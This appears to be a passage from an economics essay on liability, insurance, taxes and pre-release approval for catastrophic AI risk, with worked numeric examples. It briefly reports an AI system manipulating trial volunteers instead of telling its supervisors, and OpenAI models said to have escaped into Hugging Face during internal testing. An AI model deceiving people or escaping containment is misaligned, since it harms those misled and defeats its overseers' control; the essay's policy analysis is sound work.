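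Better monitoring would change the race. In a stag hunt, each firm needs to know that its rival is holding back. Inspectors who could confirm this would make restraint easier, but they might also reveal how capable each firm's systems are. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, that information makes racing more dangerous. Tan expects monitoring to calm the race while both players are far from AGI, because each can see that it has time. Once one gets close, the other would see that too and might deploy an unsafe system at the last moment to avoid losing.

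## Ways to make firms face the whole loss

A firm that can't pay for a disaster may still be able to afford insurance against one. It pays the premium whether or not the disaster happens, so even a firm with modest assets can bear the expected cost of an accident whose losses would far exceed everything it owns. Taxes and approval rules also take effect before an accident, while firms pay damages only afterwards. Whether a remedy corrects scale, care or timing depends mostly on what the insurer, court or regulator can observe.

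### Why firms buy too little insurance

The firm in the worked example has $10 billion, builds 9 units and has a 0.9 per cent chance of causing a $50 billion accident. Full insurance at a fair price, equal to what the insurer expects to pay out, would cost $450 million. Without insurance, the firm expects to lose only $90 million. Four fifths of the premium would pay for losses that otherwise fall on victims, so the firm doesn't buy the insurance. Shavell proved that a risk-neutral firm never insures voluntarily if its assets are smaller than the harm it might do.

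Shavell found that under strict liability, risk-averse people buy insurance only if their assets exceed a critical level. Below that level, too much of the premium would pay for losses they could escape through bankruptcy. If insurers can see how careful each customer is, customers insure fully and take the efficient level of care. If insurers can't see this, customers buy only partial cover and generally don't take the efficient level of care, and more people go uninsured.

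Under a negligence rule, nobody in the model buys insurance, because taking due care avoids liability and costs less. Real courts make mistakes, so some people who take due care would still want insurance. But the poorest firms, whose victims most need someone else to pay, are the least likely to buy it.

### Making insurance compulsory

If the law requires full cover and insurers can observe care, a strictly liable firm pays for the whole expected loss through its premium. It then chooses the right scale and the right level of care, and may also choose a better time to start. Shavell gives the example of parents who, if they had to buy extra cover for a teenage driver, might delay letting the teenager drive unless there was a pressing need.

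If insurers can't observe care, a fully insured firm has no financial reason to take any, because carelessness doesn't raise its premium and the insurer pays for every accident.

Suppose the firm in the worked example could halve the chance of an accident by spending $3 million per unit. It would do so even without insurance, because the precaution saves it $5 million per unit. The table shows what happens when the law requires insurance and the premium rises with each unit built.

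| Insurance | Can the insurer see the precaution? | Does the firm take it? | Units built | Chance of an accident | Welfare ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Yes | 9.2 | 0.46% | 239 |
| Full cover | Yes | Yes | 7.2 | 0.36% | 259 |
| Full cover | No | No | 5 | 0.5% | 125 |
| Cover for $40 billion, with the firm paying the other $10 billion | No | Yes | 7.2 | 0.36% | 259 |

If the firm is fully insured and the insurer can't see whether it takes the precaution, the firm cuts its scale by almost half, yet an accident becomes more likely. Leaving the firm's own $10 billion at risk solves the problem here, because the firm then takes the precaution to protect its own money. An insurer that understands this can base its premium on the lower risk. But this works only when the precaution is cheap. If it cost $15 million per unit, the firm would be spending that to save itself only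 $5 million, so it would refuse unless the insurer could check.

Some governments have instead banned liability insurance. The Soviet Union did so, apparently for fear that insured people would be careless. People who would have bought insurance take more care under a ban, but they may also give up useful activities. A ban has no effect on firms that would never have bought insurance.

### Requiring a minimum level of assets

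A government could instead allow only firms that own enough to pay for much of the harm they might do to operate. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares the two approaches. An asset requirement keeps out the firms with the least to lose, which would also take the least care, but it excludes some firms whose activity would be worth more than the harm it risks.

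The best minimum asset requirement is always below the full harm. A firm whose assets fall just short of the harm behaves almost as it should, so excluding it loses a useful activity and prevents very little overinvestment. Suppose the accident in the worked example would cause $80 billion of harm. A firm with $10 billion in assets would build 9 units, at a net loss to society of $225 million. With $60 billion, it would build 4 units and society would break even. With $70 billion, it would build 3 units, for a net benefit of $15 million. The best minimum is therefore $60 billion.

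With the original $50 billion accident, even the firm with $10 billion produces a net benefit of $45 million. Excluding it would lose that benefit unless a richer firm took over the work, as larger producers did with most of the lost oil and gas output in Texas.

Compulsory insurance is better than an asset requirement if insurers can observe care. In Shavell's example, a person with $100,000 has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person expects to pay $1,000, and saves $100 by lowering the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. With $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, and the same precaution reduces it by $500. If insurers can't observe care, an asset requirement may be better because it doesn't weaken the incentives of the firms it admits.

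Neither rule would work well for the largest AI risks. No developer has anything like $5 trillion, so requiring that much in assets would amount to a ban. A much lower minimum would admit only the largest companies and still leave outsiders to bear most of a catastrophic loss. The government would also have to check developers' assets repeatedly, since a firm could meet the requirement and then borrow against those assets.

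### When insurers make their customers safer

According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, insurance reduces harm on balance if insurers' efforts to prevent claims outweigh the caution that insured firms lose. Insured firms have less reason to be careful, but insurers have reason to prevent claims. They can charge dangerous customers more, inspect them, make them pay part of each claim or refuse to cover them. They can also fund safety research and lobby for stricter laws.

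A developer that expects to bear only 4 per cent of the losses from a $5 trillion disaster has little financial incentive to prevent it, so insurance can't weaken that incentive much further. The paper therefore expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than the developer's customers, since competition does little to prevent those.

The insurer must also be willing to make the effort. Insurers that compete for customers may charge too little for risk, accept a completed checklist as proof of safety or help clients hide information from potential plaintiffs. To avoid this, the paper proposes requiring a few major developers to buy cover from a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual they own, for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. It also proposes forbidding a developer to rely on its own captive insurer.

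An insurer that would owe at most $1 billion after a $5 trillion disaster bears 0.02 per cent of the loss, so even a diligent insurer has limited reason to care about the largest losses. Like a judgment-proof firm, it gains by preventing the disaster but not by making it smaller. Its inspections could still do more good than its premiums, because the same fault might cause either a $1 billion accident or a $5 trillion one.

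### Pricing accidents that have never happened

An insurer usually estimates losses from past claims, multiplying how often each kind of accident happens by the average damage and adding up the results. This method fails when the worst possible accident has never happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the habit of expecting nothing worse than past experience the "Lucretius problem". Estimating losses from advanced AI is harder still, because nobody may have thought of some of the possible disasters.

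One proposed remedy is to have one group write detailed stories of possible disasters and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The two groups repeat the exercise as they learn more. Keeping them separate should reduce the risk that people judge a disaster likely because they wrote a vivid story about it. The detailed stories also show where someone could stop the disaster.

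Suppose past claims show a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $1 billion accident, for an expected loss of $10 million a year. The writers then describe a $500 billion disaster, and the underwriters put its yearly chance at one in 10,000. This adds $50 million to the expected yearly loss, so the fair premium rises sixfold, to $60 million. Working through a story can also lower an estimate if it shows that many unlikely things would have to go wrong together.

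The American government already runs part of such an exercise for terrorism. In 2024 it asked insurers how much they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and it specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar but larger exercise for AI.

But insurers answering the Atlanta question were told to assume that the bomb had gone off. They had to estimate only the damage, which is easier than estimating the probability. If the underwriters in the example were wrong about the probability by a factor of ten in either direction, the fair charge for the $500 billion disaster could be anywhere from $5 million to $500 million a year.

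Estimates for AI may also go out of date quickly. In a RAND exercise published in 2024, which Carpenter and colleagues discuss, a language model made little difference to teams planning a biological attack. Two years later, Anthropic warned investors that its most capable models could help people seeking dangerous weapons. An insurer that based a premium on the 2024 result would have needed to reconsider that premium with each new generation of models.

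Investors who buy catastrophe bonds lend money that they lose if a specified disaster happens, and they charge extra interest for the risk. On a $1 billion bond with a 1 per cent yearly chance of total loss, fair extra interest is about $10 million a year. If investors could see that better safety work had halved that chance, the extra interest would fall to about $5 million.

Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026), in *AI Risk Bonds*, propose a version for AI in which investors would consider both a system's likely impact and how predictably it behaves. Riskier developers would pay more to raise money. The proposal concerns present-day systems and would be harder to extend to the largest disasters. Investors who put in $1 billion lose the same amount whether the damage is $10 billion or $10 trillion, so the interest rate gives the developer no reason to prevent the additional damage.

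One advantage of a bond over ordinary insurance is that investors provide the money in advance, so victims don't have to worry that a disaster will bankrupt the insurer as well as the developer.

### Extra damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro, proposes making AI developers pay for catastrophic risk when something smaller goes wrong. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, if a company's AI system did harm that the company could pay for, but that could easily have become an uninsurable catastrophe, the company would pay for the harm plus punitive damages for the uninsurable risk it had created.

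In Noema's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a drug with dangerous side effects. When it can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, it manipulates people into taking part instead of reporting the difficulty to its supervisors. Ordinary damages would cover the participants' injuries. Punitive damages would also account for the harm that a system that misleads people to reach its goals might cause elsewhere.

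A court can make up for damages it could never collect after a catastrophe by adding to the damages for smaller accidents. In the worked example, an accident does $50 billion of harm, but the firm has only $10 billion, so it escapes the other $40 billion. Each unit adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of that accident, so the firm escapes an expected loss of $40 million per unit. Suppose each unit also has a 2 per cent chance of a near miss, which has the same cause but does only $1 million of harm. If the court adds $2 billion to the damages for each near miss, the firm expects to pay another $40 million per unit. The firm then faces the full expected loss of $50 million per unit and builds 5 units instead of 9.

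In general, if p is the chance of the disaster, r the chance of a near miss, h the harm from the disaster and A the firm's assets, the extra damages should be

p(h − A)/r.

The firm must be able to pay this sum, so near misses have to be at least (h − A)/A times as common as disasters. For the $50 billion accident, they must be four times as common. For a developer with $400 billion, they would have to be 11.5 times as common if the disaster did $5 trillion of harm, and 124 times as common if it did $50 trillion.

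The extra damages also encourage care, provided that the same precautions prevent both kinds of accident. A precaution that halved the chance of both would save the firm $25 million per unit, the same amount it saves society. A precaution that prevented only the disaster would save the firm $5 million, while one that prevented only near misses would save it $20 million but do almost nothing for anyone else. The firm might therefore spend heavily on preventing near misses, which are visible warning signs, and leave the underlying danger in place.

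Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, model products that partly run themselves, such as self-driving cars. They find that making a company pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can stop it from giving its products too much autonomy. This can raise welfare even if it also discourages research. A well-designed rule can achieve the best outcome if the company's research makes its AI safer in general.

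Liability can't achieve the best outcome if the research aims specifically at extreme risks, probably because such research does little to reduce the ordinary accidents the company pays for. In the version published in the Economic Journal in 2026, Chen and Hua add that regulation limiting extreme risk can do better than liability in this case.

Weil's proposal would also be hard for courts to apply. To set the $2 billion in the example, a court would need to know the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If it overestimated that chance tenfold, it would order a firm that owns $10 billion to pay $20 billion. A regulator setting a tax faces the same problem, but it can employ specialists and revise its estimate each year.

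American law is a further obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is 2,000 times the compensation. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or reckless indifference, so a developer that had taken reasonable care might owe none, however dangerous its system.

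### When liability discourages the search for danger

Hiding a near miss would be worth $2 billion to the firm in the example. Even ordinary damages can discourage a firm from studying its own hazards, as they did at DuPont, where executives put off a study of PFOA until someone sued. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this incentive is especially dangerous for AI because the companies building the most capable models have most of the knowledge needed to discover how those models might cause a disaster, so the rest of society depends on them to investigate.

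Suppose a model has a hidden flaw that will do $1 billion of harm unless the developer spends $300 million to fix it. Victims have a 20 per cent chance of proving their case if the developer never investigated, and an 80 per cent chance if it investigated and ignored the result, because its own files are evidence against it. The table compares what the developer expects to pay under ordinary damages and under a rule that triples damages for companies that never investigated.

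| Developer's choice | Expected cost, ordinary damages ($ million) | Expected cost, triple damages for not investigating ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Don't investigate | 200 | 600 |
| Investigate and fix the flaw | 300 | 300 |
| Investigate and ignore the flaw | 800 | 800 |

With ordinary damages, the developer does best by not investigating, although this costs society $1 billion instead of $300 million. Triple damages make investigating the better choice. Ramakrishnan suggests such penalties for developers that fail to investigate and disclose harm, fail to hire independent evaluators, or cause a catastrophe after leaving out a precaution that a comparable developer used.

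Threatening a firm with triple damages is pointless if it couldn't pay even ordinary damages. Ramakrishnan therefore also considers holding directors and executives personally liable after a catastrophe if their company never hired independent evaluators. Their wealth would cover very little of the damage, but they might fear losing it, as the New England bankers with more to lose evidently did.

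Liability can also discourage some precautions. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can record how people use it, but one that publishes the model's weights generally can't, so victims may be unable to prove that criminals used that model. Publishing the weights can therefore expose a company to less liability even though it is more dangerous. Strict liability alone doesn't solve this, because victims must still show which model caused the harm. Under a negligence rule, a court could treat publishing the weights without a good reason as careless in itself.

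Ramakrishnan gives a second reason to prefer negligence for the largest disasters. If a developer would go bankrupt whether its model did $1 trillion or $5 trillion of damage, strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer way of releasing the model. Under negligence, doing so might free it from liability.

This advantage depends on courts recognising what reasonable care requires, and a careful developer might still operate on too large a scale. Ramakrishnan thinks courts could deal with at least part of that problem. American judges have held that a drug company can be negligent simply by selling a drug too harmful for anyone to take. By the same reasoning, releasing a dangerous model could be negligent even if nobody knew how to make it safer. Courts could then judge the decision to release a particular model, but they would find it much harder to decide that a company had released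 too many models when each was safe enough on its own.

A developer that has caused a disaster may also gamble for resurrection, as failing banks do. Lawsuits can take years, and meanwhile the developer might rush out a more powerful model, hoping to earn enough to survive.

Ramakrishnan has become less confident in liability as AI has advanced. In 2024 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now thinks they are emerging and that the law should require developers to investigate risks under the supervision of officials or independent experts before any harm occurs.

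### Taxes, tests and approval before release

Safety regulation corrects a firm's level of care more reliably than the scale of its activity, as Shavell notes, because a firm that follows the rules doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen. A tax on each unit or a limit on the number of units can correct scale too.

In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell compared regulation, which applies before harm occurs, with liability, which applies afterward. Liability gives too weak an incentive when firms can't pay or victims may not sue, while a regulator may not know how dangerous each firm is. Using both is therefore usually better than using either alone. The regulator can set a basic standard, and liability still gives firms that know they are unusually dangerous some reason to exceed it.

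That argument assumes that firms understand their own risks. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study developers who sincerely believe that their technology is safer than the regulator thinks. As in Gans's model, there are two periods, and a wider release in the first is more likely to reveal whether the product is harmful. A developer can therefore test its product on a limited group of users, then expand the release or withdraw it.

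A simplified example shows how beliefs matter. Releasing the product to everyone earns $100 million in each period. The regulator thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a full release does $500 million of harm in each period, but the developer puts the chance at 10 per cent. A test's chance of revealing whether a full release is harmful is the square root of the share of users tested, so it is 10 per cent for a test on 1 per cent of users and 50 per cent for a test on 25 per cent. The table compares three policies using the regulator's beliefs.

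| Policy | Share of users in the first period | Expected welfare over both periods ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| The developer pays for any harm after it happens | 100% | −40 |
| The developer pays a tax equal to the expected harm | 20% | 6.75 |
| The regulator limits the test, then decides on approval | 9% | 9 |

Charging for harm afterwards doesn't stop the developer from releasing the product to everyone at once, because it expects to pay only $50 million if it does. The tax on a full release is $200 million whatever the developer believes, which is enough to prevent it. But the developer still runs too large a test, because it is more confident that the test will show the product to be safe and so sees more value in finding out.

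The government could correct this by raising the tax to $250 million for this developer. A developer that put the chance of harm at 30 per cent would need a tax of only about $217 million. The government can't see what each developer believes, and if it asks, each has reason to exaggerate its worry so that it pays less. With a single tax rate, developers will generally choose tests of the wrong size.

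Limiting the test to 9 per cent of users avoids this problem. Every developer more optimistic than the regulator wants to test on at least that share, so all of them choose exactly 9 per cent. The regulator then approves or withdraws the product based on the test results. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this two-stage rule gives the best outcome in their model, even though the regulator never learns what developers believe.

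The rule also works for developers with few assets, since it doesn't depend on collecting money after harm. If nobody can reverse a release, testing can't inform any later decision. The regulator should then allow the product only if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm.

In the example, most of the improvement comes from acting before the harm. Replacing payment after the harm with a tax beforehand raises welfare by almost $47 million, and replacing the tax with a limit adds only about $2 million. A government that could collect a tax but not supervise tests would therefore lose little here, though it might lose more if the figures were different.

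The bigger weakness is that Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare using the regulator's beliefs. If the developer were right about the 10 per cent chance of harm, releasing the product to everyone at once would yield an expected $140 million over the two periods. The regulator's limit would yield only $31.5 million, mainly because small tests often reveal nothing and the regulator then refuses approval. So the case for requiring approval depends on having reason to trust the regulator's judgement more than that of a company that profits from the product.

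Financial regulators already use similar tests. In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms try products on a few customers under supervision, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the idea. Guerreiro and colleagues see Anthropic's limited release of Mythos as a voluntary test of this kind, but they expect voluntary tests to be too large because developers ignore most of the harm to outsiders.

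A test of this kind is more useful for harms that appear quickly and often. Testing with a small group of users is unlikely to reveal a one-in-a-million disaster, and one mistake during the test could be enough to cause it. Approval for public release also doesn't cover what happens inside the company. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face escaped during internal testing, so rules for the most dangerous systems would have to begin earlier.

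### When nobody would be left to sue

Human extinction would leave no victims to bring a case and no court to hear it, so the threat of damages can't discourage a company from risking extinction. A minimum asset requirement doesn't help either, because the assets matter only if someone can claim them.

Compulsory insurance also fails to charge developers for the risk of extinction. A fair premium covers only the claims that the insurer expects to pay, and nobody could make a claim after extinction. Suppose a developer has $200 billion of cover, a 1 per cent chance of causing a survivable disaster that uses all of it, and a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction. The fair premium is $2 billion, all of it for the survivable disaster, so removing only the risk of extinction wouldn't change the premium. Investors in a catastrophe bond would have no reason to charge for extinction either, since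 they couldn't use the money afterwards.

Insurance can still reduce the risk indirectly if the same precautions prevent smaller disasters. Weil's extra damages can reduce it more directly, because a court would collect them while people were still alive to benefit. But they wouldn't work if the first serious failure of a new system were the fatal one, because there would be no earlier near miss to punish.

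Taxes, approval rules and Tan's deposit do not depend on anyone surviving the catastrophe, because they apply before the system is deployed. A tax would be hard to set, though. Jones values each life at $10 million, and at that value the deaths of 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. If each unit had a one-in-a-million chance of causing those deaths, that would justify a tax of $3.4 billion per unit. No unit in the worked example earns more than $100 million, so the tax would amount to a ban unless the government thought the chance was below about one in 34 million.

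Nobody can measure a probability that small for a new technology, so a tax would imply precision the government doesn't have. An approval rule could instead require evidence about particular dangers, such as whether a system can copy itself to outside computers or help someone make a biological weapon. The rule would still have to apply to every developer able to build such a system, including those in other countries, because a company refused approval would be no safer if a rival released one.
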